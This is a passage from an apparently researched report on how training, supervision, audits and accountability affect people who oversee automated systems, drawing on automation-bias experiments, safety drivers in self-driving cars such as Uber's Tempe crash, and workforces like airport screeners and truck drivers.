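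For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it stayed silent on two of ten faults, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected. A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid stayed silent on the tenth and thirteenth faults, gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth, and handled the other 11 correctly.

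| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also experienced silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Both groups had received the warning, so the experiment compares practice with instruction, and the group with practice did far better at the first silent failure. The groups were tiny, and these percentages stand for about eight students in one and two in the other, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Practice also got people to catch events that the automation did not announce, which none of Skitka's remedies had done. A car's failure to brake for a stopped vehicle is an event of this kind.

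By the second silent failure, the groups performed equally. The students without practice had caught up, presumably because they had just seen the aid fail, and those with practice had not got worse. In a car, the first silent failure may cause a crash, so training that prepares drivers for it is very valuable even if experience would later teach them the same lesson. A loan officer, by contrast, learns nothing from missing an error, even repeatedly, unless somebody points it out.

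Practice with silent failures did not make students less likely to follow the false diagnosis. About three-quarters followed it, in roughly equal numbers in the two groups. One in five of those who followed it had looked up all the information needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse pattern. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they saw fail.

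Manzey later co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review which states that training cannot prevent automation bias. In the review, the term covers both missing events and following wrong advice. These results support that claim only in its weaker sense, that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

An employer that wants to use this method must first identify every important kind of failure, then give overseers practice with each. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why teaching users a language model's failure patterns had not fully stopped them from relying on it too much. They found sizeable groups of questions on which the model was prone to error, so the problem was not a lack of patterns to teach. An employer that buys its system from a supplier may be badly placed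 to find such groups. A bank, for example, could start with the errors it has already discovered, but its staff might then learn to watch for those and keep trusting the system everywhere else.

### How long training lasts, and the comparison with drivers

Most of these trials tested people very soon after training. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts straight after the talk, Bahner and colleagues tested the students in the same session as their training with the aid, and the pupils took their test two days after training. An employer can't tell from these results what staff will do after three months with a system that is nearly always right.

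Researchers followed drivers for longer, recording the Boston commuters on camera for four weeks after their training. In the two groups that had heard mainly about the system's limits, distraction with the system on more than tripled from the first two weeks to the last two. If Reagan and colleagues had stopped after two days, their training might have looked like a success as well. The apparent difference in how well training works for drivers and overseers may therefore come partly from how long researchers followed them.

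A study that Kamali and colleagues cite found that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true from false headlines by 26.5%, but the effect did not persist.

The Volvo drivers had no practice with silent failures, so such practice might still work on the road, and an employer need not provide it. A carmaker could offer new owners an hour in a simulator where the car ignores a stationary lorry, and a licensing authority could require it. An employer's main advantage is that it can call its overseers back for another session when the effect wears off, as it probably will, whereas a carmaker has little power to make owners return.

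### Warning cues and the order of work

Employers can also change what overseers see. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to set expectations. The second rated the accuracy of the particular recommendation with a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

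Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so their training had evidently left room for improvement. The models and physicians differed from those in the earlier trial, so this gain can't be treated as recovering half of the 14 points found there. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure does not show which recommendation to doubt.

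The cues depend on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake as the first, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust that diagnosis more than before. An employer using such cues would need to know how often this happens.

The experiment in Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, enrolled 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and gave two-thirds of them 12 classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. Some had to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. On the problems with misleading advice, those who recorded their judgement first had about 1.9 times the odds of giving a correct final answer with the right reason, and 60% lower odds of copying the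 advice completely. When the advice was good, the order made no statistically significant difference.

This result is clearer than Xu and colleagues', in which the order had no reliable effect on final accuracy. Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation required no course on AI, and software can enforce that order on every case, so the practice should not fade as a memory of training does. But a reviewer with sixty files to close can type anything to unlock the recommendation, and only someone who compares the first answers with the final ones would notice.

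## Employed drivers who supervised automated cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars employ safety drivers to sit in test vehicles, watch the automated driving and take over when needed. Safety drivers have a manager who can check on them, unlike the Boston commuters and the people tested in most of the training trials. Their task resembles that of a private owner with Level 2 assistance, but a company chooses its safety drivers, trains them, and can film or dismiss them. If private owners stop watching because nobody controls them, safety drivers should do much better.

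### Google's commuting employees

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to volunteers from its staff who did not work on the self-driving project, for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, the volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on (*Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles*, 2015). Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

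Over the following weeks, the drivers paid less attention than they had promised. While travelling at 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Waymo attributes this inattention to how quickly people trust a technology once they see it work. The team considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but chose to build cars that need no driver, partly because it suspected that holding a bored person's attention would be about as hard as automating the driving fully.

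Google employed these volunteers but used few of an employer's powers over them. It had not hired them to monitor anything. Waymo's account mentions no practice with failures, no penalty for looking away, and nobody who watched the footage and stepped in during the trial. The volunteers were therefore in much the same position as the Boston commuters. The trial does suggest that promising to pay attention and being filmed are not enough to keep drivers attentive, even when their employer is the one filming.

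The company's account omits how many people took part and how many lapsed. The company also had a reason to tell the story, because it supports the decision to do without a driver. Still, the pattern is plausible because it matches the Boston recordings.

People whose only task is to supervise the car may also become less attentive. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people take turns acting as safety drivers on a route in Sydney while an infrared camera tracked which way they were facing. Over 25 laps, attention fell as the participants got used to the system. The researchers classed 10 of the laps as low in attention, but that number means little because their algorithm divides laps into a higher- and a lower-attention group however attentive the drivers are. The participants were also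 not employed as safety drivers, so they had no job to lose.

### Uber's controls before the Tempe crash

In Tempe, Arizona, Uber employed 254 people to supervise its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. The operator was looking down towards a phone at the bottom of the centre console, looked up about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

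An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a police re-enactment at the same time of night, in which the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away. At 45 mph, the test car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. The police driver was going slowly and knew what to look for, so the operator would have had less time than that, but surely more than one second.

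Uber had taken many of the steps expected of an employer in the reply to the critics. The table lists these steps and their gaps, based on the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* and, for the camera checks, IEEE Spectrum.

| Measure | What Uber did | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interview, checks of driving and criminal records, written test of driving knowledge | No stated test of attentiveness |
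| Training | Three weeks in the classroom, on a test track and on public roads, with exams | Outside auditors later recommended proficiency tests and recurrent training |
| Phone ban | Dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car | No record that this operator had signed the phone policy or received training on the penalties |
| Experience | 152 hours in autonomous mode and 73 passes of the test route | Familiarity can increase complacency |
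| Reward | A performance award for the last quarter of 2017 | The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative |
| Second operator | Two operators in each car until autumn 2017 | This operator worked alone from 25 October 2017 |
| Rest | A compulsory break after 4.5 hours of driving | No policy on fatigue |
| Audit | A camera in the car and a policy of random checks on footage and logs | No records to show whether or when anyone had checked for phone use |

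The training was substantial. Trainees first took a test after each block of instruction, and then an experienced operator coached them for two weeks. They learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also practised for encounters with cyclists and jaywalkers, so the operator in the crash had prepared for almost exactly the event that led to it. However, the NTSB's account of the course mentions no drills in which the automation failed without warning, the kind of practice that helped Bahner and colleagues' students.

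Removing the second operator also removed someone who could see and report what the first was doing. The co-pilot's job was to call out road signs and abnormal driving by the car, and, according to IEEE Spectrum, Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the safety rules. It would have been hard to watch a phone for a whole trip with such a colleague in the next seat. The test cars had also carried paying passengers, but this operator last picked one up in October 2017, and Uber ended the service in November. For more than four months, the camera was probably the only regular means of seeing what the operator was doing.

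The award covered the quarter in which the operator began to work alone. The operator may well have deserved it on its own criteria, because managers could see how the operator dealt with colleagues and behaved in the 10 to 15 minutes of debriefing after each shift. But they could not tell from this where the operator looked while driving.

The timing of the lapse matters for choosing a remedy. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the operator had put the phone by the console at the start of the trip and looked at it throughout. The lapse was closer to complacency, or to rule-breaking by someone who expected nothing to happen on the 73rd or 74th lap, and was not a vigilance decrement. Tiredness may still have contributed, because the operator was almost six hours into a 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. shift.

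### Did Uber fail to use its powers, or did training fail?

NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, but it did not list inadequate training.

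Defenders of trained oversight can therefore argue that Uber had the power to monitor and discipline its operators but did not use it. Uber filmed the operator and threatened dismissal in its rules, but the threat meant little if nobody looked at the film. Checking it would have taken little staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber had reviewed a random ten minutes of footage from each of its 254 operators every week. That would have taken about 42 hours a week, or one full-time job. This operator worked alone for 20 weeks. Over that time, someone who used a phone in a fifth of such ten-minute stretches would have had about a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

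Critics can reply that training failed even though the operator had also been selected for the job, had signed an agreement to follow company policy, had months of experience and worked under threat of dismissal. Private owners have none of these, except perhaps the experience, yet the operator still did what many of them do.

The crash shows that a selected and trained employee may stop watching when nobody checks, so deployers that train their overseers but don't check on them may not be doing enough. It doesn't show that training fails under close supervision, because there is no sign that Uber supervised its operators closely. The defenders' argument is also less useful to them than it first appears. If checking the footage would have prevented the crash, then the company lacked supervision and audit, and we still don't know how much the three weeks of training contributed.

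One operator out of 254 is a poor sample. The cameras could have shown how many of the others looked at phones, but Uber couldn't show investigators that anyone had used them to find out. There is also some evidence of operators doing their job. IEEE Spectrum mentions 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Most were minor rear-end collisions, and in one a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision and hit a parked vehicle instead.

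Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in every car. It limited each operator to four hours at the wheel per shift, with no more than two hours between breaks, and began monitoring the cabin live for distraction. It also added medical examinations, drug screening, and training on distraction and fatigue, and kept the Volvos' built-in automatic braking switched on. At first, the cars went no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

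Even a perfect record afterwards couldn't have shown which of these changes worked, but some fit the facts of the crash better than others. A two-hour limit would not have stopped an operator who was distracted within the first 19 minutes, although less total time at the wheel might have reduced tiredness. A colleague or a live monitor could have noticed the phone almost at once. Automatic braking might have slowed the car even if both people missed the danger. Camera-based coaching of truck drivers gives better evidence on monitoring than Uber's short return to the road.

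### Contacts that Waymo's operators prevented

Crash reports count the failures that safety drivers missed, but judging how useful the drivers are also requires a count of the failures they caught. Waymo published an estimate of that count in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and another 65,000 miles without one. Where an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done in the next few seconds without the takeover.

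The cars touched another vehicle, person or object 20 times. In 27 other cases, the operator took over and avoided a contact that the simulation predicted. The published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because Schwall and colleagues counted two of the 20 by their simulated outcomes, since the operator had made those contacts milder. One actual contact happened in a car with no operator. Excluding that one, operators prevented 27 (59%) of the 46 actual or predicted contacts.

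In one of these cases, a car drove towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. In four others, a driver tried to pass on the right as the Waymo vehicle was about to turn right, and the operator took over before it could turn across the other driver's path. Operators made the largest difference in the worst cases. Of the eight outcomes serious enough to set off an airbag, five happened only in simulation.

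The operators appear to have missed few contacts that they could have prevented, so it would be wrong to conclude that their miss rate was 41%. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, including the one without an operator, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, usually while the Waymo car was stopped or moving slowly. An operator watching the road ahead could have done little about that. In the other four, someone else ran into the car, backed into it, moved into its lane or ran a red light.

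But nearly all the contacts, actual and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user, so neither figure measures how well operators catch errors by the automation. Some of the operators' successes were therefore ordinary defensive driving. The count also leaves out occasions when the car made a mistake, the operator didn't notice and luck prevented a contact. There could have been many of these over a year of driving.

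The operators had to stay ready for very rare events. They prevented one contact about every 226,000 miles. Assuming the cars averaged 25 mph, that is one in roughly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. They took over much more often. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation, so there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety, but they gave operators something to do. A driver also loses very little by taking over unnecessarily, unlike an overseer who has to justify each override.

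The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulations, which Schwall and colleagues call informative but not definitive. Waymo simulated other drivers' reactions with a proprietary model that gives one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. If other drivers would have braked or swerved sooner than in the simulations, the operators prevented fewer than 27 contacts. Waymo also had an interest in publishing good results, although a large number of prevented contacts makes its software look worse, even if it makes its operators look good.

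Despite these limits, the data are the best evidence that employed people can supervise an automated car usefully over a long period, but they don't show why. Waymo calls the operators highly trained, but the study didn't compare them with untrained operators or private owners, and it doesn't report how often they looked away or how closely managers checked on them. Uber's operators were also trained, so training alone doesn't obviously explain any difference between the two companies.

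### Safety monitors in robotaxis

More recently, companies have put employees in robotaxis that carry paying passengers. Public records of this work mostly describe crashes, so they cover the monitors' failures and few of their successes.

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with a paid monitor in each car. According to Electrek (2025), the monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a switch that could stop the vehicle. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says its average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. By these figures, the monitored robotaxis crashed about four times as often per mile as the average Tesla driver.

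The comparison is unfair to the monitors. A monitor was in the car during all the crashes covered in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and Alvarez (2026) sorts the same crashes by cause in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. In eight, someone else hit the Tesla, often while it was stopped at a red light or a stop sign. Many were also so minor that an ordinary driver might never have reported them.

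Of the other nine, one involved a dog that ran into the road and one a punctured tyre. In five, the car touched a stationary object while the automated system was driving: a chain across a car-park entrance, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. All but one of these five happened at 6 mph or less, and an attentive person in the driver's seat might well have prevented them. A monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car but could hardly steer it, and may not have seen how close a mirror on the far side was to the tow truck. Even attentive monitors may therefore have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access.

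In the last two crashes, the car had stopped or needed help with navigation, and the monitor asked for support. A remote operator then took control and drove one car into a metal fence at 8 mph and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Taking over is a separate skill from noticing failures, and training in noticing failures would not have prevented these crashes.

Tesla began to remove the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), written by a critic of the company, reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September. That is about one every 80,000 miles, a lower rate than Fortune's estimate for the period with monitors. If the monitors had been preventing many crashes, one would expect the rate to rise when they left, so the figures give no sign that they were essential. But the figures can't show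 that the monitors were useless, because the software had changed in the meantime and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where it expected the cars to cope. The driverless rate was also not steady, with nine of the 24 crashes in August alone.

The central question about crashes at Avride, another robotaxi company, is whether operators had time to act. In May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was investigating 16 of the company's crashes. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride said that a trained safety operator had been supervising the car in every case and that other road users had caused many of the crashes. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) notes that only one of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene.

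The other 15 operators may have been watching, since a report can omit a failed attempt to intervene. Avride gave a different explanation when it recalled its cars in August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could move sideways without enough warning, which left the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". Training and supervision can't help an overseer who has no time to respond.

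That explanation fits some of the crashes better than others. The Autopian quotes NHTSA's finding that the cars also failed to slow for stopped vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator who is watching the road can usually see a stopped vehicle in advance. Quartz (2026) puts Avride's fleet at about 200 cars, but without their mileage or a count of the crashes their operators prevented, we can't calculate how often operators failed to intervene when needed.

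One case leaves less doubt about the driver's attention. In November 2025, a passenger in San Francisco posted a video of a Tesla safety driver who, the passenger said, had fallen asleep behind the wheel at least three times during one ride. According to The Daily Dot's *Rider says Tesla robotaxi says "safety driver" fell asleep repeatedly*, the car's alert woke him, and the passenger said that Tesla had not answered a complaint for more than a week. The car was therefore monitoring him, but its alert did not end his shift. If the passenger's account is right, an employer that received the same alert could have replaced him after the first time. This single incident does not show how common sleeping is among safety drivers.

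### Rules for selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers

Twenty months after the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that covers much of what Uber had lacked. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) advises companies to choose licensed drivers with at least three years' experience and no recent serious violations, as Uber largely did. It also recommends interviews and questionnaires about their attitude to safety. Candidates should be interested in new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and should expect it to fail. These criteria select against complacency, which Uber's standards did not mention, but the guidance cites no evidence that an interview can identify people who will still be watching months later.

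The training includes practice with planted failures, which the consortium calls fault injection. On a closed course or in a simulator, trainers put the car into situations beyond its abilities or degrade the system, and the driver has to recognise the problem and take over. Drivers repeat these exercises in refresher courses because they seldom need the skills on the road. The consortium also recommends frequent, random exercises that teach drivers to notice when their attention is slipping. This training resembles the practice that worked in the laboratory more closely than any other training that employers have given to people who supervise cars.

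On the road, the guidance suggests a 15-minute break every two hours, bans personal devices for the driver and calls for monitoring the driver's state. If the monitoring system can't give warnings in real time, the company should review the recordings periodically. Uber had promised such reviews in its policy, so the rule will help only if somebody can verify that the company follows it.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two people in the car only for early-stage testing, which seems inconsistent with its other advice. It accepts that staying vigilant becomes harder as failures become rarer, as in Koopman and Osyk's model, and says that monitoring may matter more as the technology matures. Failures are most frequent in early testing, so that is when a lone driver has most reason to stay alert. A second person may well be useful then for taking notes and watching the system,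 but if the purpose is to keep the driver attentive, the company will need that person more later on.

The guidance also says that companies should never evaluate drivers by injecting faults on public roads. This is sensible, but it rules out the best form of audit, which is to test people during their ordinary work. A bank can slip test cases into a loan officer's workload without harming anyone, if it corrects the decisions in time. A company that tests cars can inject faults on a track, but drivers expect trouble there. In traffic, it can check only where drivers look and how they respond to failures that happen to occur. AI overseers who review cases therefore have an advantage over all drivers, employed or private, as long as their employers use such test cases.

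SAE's standard for road testing, J3018, covers similar topics, including training, workload, monitoring and debriefing. The blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends the standard but says it includes little on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk. The post adds that the standard seems to assume training will make testing acceptably safe.

Pennsylvania has gone further and let training replace a second person in the car. According to NTSB, the state's 2018 guidance requires two people on roads with limits above 25 mph, but allows a single driver if the company presents evidence of an enhanced training plan. This could be reasonable if the training included fault injection and the company showed that lone drivers did as well as pairs. But as NTSB describes the condition, it covers only the training plan, not how well the drivers perform afterward. The trained operator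 in Tempe stopped watching while alone in the car, which is a reason to want evidence of drivers' performance before letting training replace the second person.

The newest rule certifies individual drivers. In July 2026, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) set out a procedure, J3300/3, in which certified examiners test safety drivers' skills and grant an endorsement at one of several levels. Drivers can show the endorsement to new employers, which should make hiring easier, especially for small companies that can't run their own test track. It is less useful as evidence that drivers will pay attention at work, because they have every reason to concentrate during an examination. The operator in the Tempe crash had passed every test in Uber's course about eight months earlier.

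## What supervision and audit achieve in other workforces

Passing an examination shows that people can do a job while an examiner watches. Some employers also test or film their staff during ordinary work. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and haulage companies film their drivers and discuss the footage with them. Researchers have measured some of the effects of these practices, which gives an idea of what employers can achieve by means other than training.

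### Fictional weapons in airport X-ray images

Airport screeners search for weapons that almost never appear, and they spend only three to five seconds on an average image, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. Many airports therefore use a form of seeded test case called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records hits and misses, and when the screener reports the threat, it reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners whose hit rates are too low must stop work under EU rules until they have had remedial training and passed a test.

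At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threat images. They may catch fewer real threats, because some of the images look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in a tray but only 8% of those showing bags. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie in plain view on top of a small purse. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, so fake-looking images can't explain most of their success.

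A realistic image still differs from a weapon that someone has tried to hide. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The two tests were probably in different countries, so the gap between 12% and 70% doesn't measure how much seeded cases overstate staff performance. But an employer that writes its own test cases should expect them to be easier than the errors it hasn't thought of.

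*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat projection, compared with airports that didn't. But the authorities keep screeners' results secret, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the gain.

In experiments from the same paper, students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of ordinary searches. In one block, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches, all containing a target, among 150 ordinary ones. The share of targets students found in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no reliable rise in false alarms. Feedback on the planted targets raised accuracy overall, but students also improved without it. The researchers conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

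The students were taught nothing new between the blocks, so seeded cases can improve detection without a course. Two details of the study limit what an employer can expect, though. When all the planted targets were one letter, students became no better at finding the other. Bahner and colleagues' students similarly learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. Planted searches also made up a quarter of the total, so an overseer with 200 real cases a day would need about 67 planted ones to match that share.

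### Truck drivers on camera

Truck drivers at haulage companies mostly work alone, and a manager may see little more than whether the truck arrives on time. Uber had a similar problem in Tempe, where nobody could show that managers had checked the camera footage. In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors*, Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied what happened when managers at one long-haul and one short-haul carrier could watch footage of their drivers. A recorder saved 12 seconds of video of the road and the driver's face whenever the truck braked, accelerated or turned sharply. For the first four weeks, neither drivers nor managers received feedback. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the recorder saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers.

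| | Long-haul carrier (36 drivers) | Short-haul carrier (41 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related events per 10,000 miles, first 4 weeks | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Safety-related events per 10,000 miles, next 13 weeks | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Change in all events | −38% | −52% |
| Change in severe events (not statistically significant) | −59% | −44% |
| Usual feedback from managers | Coaching, with video for 13 drivers | General messages to all drivers |

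These are large improvements, but it isn't clear what caused them. In the full results, published in the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), the bigger fall came at the carrier whose managers barely coached anyone. The report suggests that it was enough for drivers there to get some feedback and know that the company was monitoring them. At the long-haul carrier, events fell by 42% among the 13 drivers who reviewed a video with a manager and by 34% among the other 23. The report treats only the first fall as statistically significant, but the two are close, and the first would narrowly fail the usual two-sided test. Severe events fell by 75% among the 13 drivers, but those drivers had started with about ten times the others' rate, and extreme rates tend to fall without any intervention.

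Neither carrier kept a comparison group of drivers without feedback. A later trial included one and followed 315 vehicles in local trucking and oil and gas support for about two years. Risky driving fell most when supervisors watched the videos with drivers and coached them. Warning lights alone did no better than no feedback, so the flashing light is less likely to explain the short-haul carrier's improvement. Timing may also matter, as Truck Drivers US's *How effective are in cab monitoring and coaching systems* reports that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found coaching worked better within a week of the event.

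The results support the claim that drivers behave better when somebody with authority over them, not necessarily an employer, reviews their driving. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's report also describes a study by McGehee and colleagues, in which newly licensed teenagers had similar recorders in their own cars and reviewed the clips with their parents every week. Events fell from 8.6 per 1,000 miles to 3.6 in the first nine weeks and 2.1 in the next nine. New drivers improve with practice anyway, so the reviews can't account for the whole drop. Still, supervision seems possible in a private car if the driver answers to someone, though most adult owners of Level 2 cars don't.

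Coaching also depends on a signal that identifies which 12 seconds managers should watch. A driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds on an empty road doesn't trigger the recorder, and a loan officer who approves a file without reading it doesn't produce a signal either.

### What staff have to answer for

Staff may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions, but that depends on what they have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in a flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer false instructions. Having to answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this effect. A bank that questions loan officers about how many files they have left unclosed is therefore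 unlikely to make them check more carefully.

Holding professionals accountable may have less effect than holding students accountable, as it did with the pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots may feel answerable for a flight even if no researcher plans to interview them, but students in a simulation have little reason to. If so, employers would gain most by holding accountable the staff who have come to see approval as a formality.

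The evidence on accountability in people working with automation is limited. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies, and in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins told 20 people that an interview would follow a computer game and another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with an automated partner, but not reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. These differences may have arisen because the second group believed that nothing they did counted. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

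In other fields, holding people accountable for results has worked better than holding them accountable for method. In a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, those accountable for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for the quality of their reasoning. This suggests judging AI overseers by the errors they catch rather than by whether they opened each file and ticked each box. The finding may not fully apply to them, because forecasters eventually learn what happened, while a bank may never learn that it refused a good borrower.

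Incentives can have a similar effect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because they are usually rewarded for it, and reports an experiment with 180 participants in which better-aligned incentives significantly reduced overreliance. BCG's bonuses for good work in general did not prevent overreliance, so the reward probably has to depend on catching errors, which the employer must then be able to count.

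### Selection, breaks and second readers

An employer that wants to select good overseers needs to show that its test predicts performance on the job. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection*, students and professionals took ten short tests of visual ability and reasoning, and about two weeks later searched simulated X-ray images for guns and knives. A bank could copy this design by giving applicants a short test and then a batch of credit recommendations with known faults, and keeping the test only if the two sets of scores correlated. But a correlation over two weeks wouldn't identify the people who will still be checking after a year.

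Rules on breaks are stricter than the evidence supports. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, regulations limit continuous work to 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening and 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. But in one airport study, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could stop when they liked caught as many fictional threats as those who worked for 20. A study that mixed simulated data into live air traffic also found no decline in vigilance over time among 16 radar operators.

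Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that breaks changed mammogram readers' willingness to raise an alarm. Readers recalled about 5% of women for further tests when they started after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. As they worked, they recalled fewer women but did not find fewer cancers, so more frequent breaks would mainly have produced more false alarms. The researchers recommend letting specialists choose the length of their own sessions. But an operator watching a fleet of robots can't pause them, so may well need a fixed rotation.

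A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30% of a system's errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the errors will get past both. But suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to everyone and each reviewer misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but about 21% will get past both. Discrimination that doesn't show in a single loan file is an error of this kind, so a second loan officer would do little to help catch it.

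Working together may also make people less careful. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as people working alone. In Skitka's flight simulations, a second crew member made no difference, but that person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments, just as a real co-pilot has other duties. The simulations therefore don't rule out a benefit from a second person with nothing else to do.

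England's breast screening programme avoids some of this by having two specialists examine each woman's mammograms independently. One laboratory experiment found that double reading reduced misses of rare targets, but another found that it didn't. An employer that pays for a second reader should at least hide the first reader's decision until the second has recorded their own.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

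Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether each report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, which is closer to a loan officer's work than baggage screening is. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

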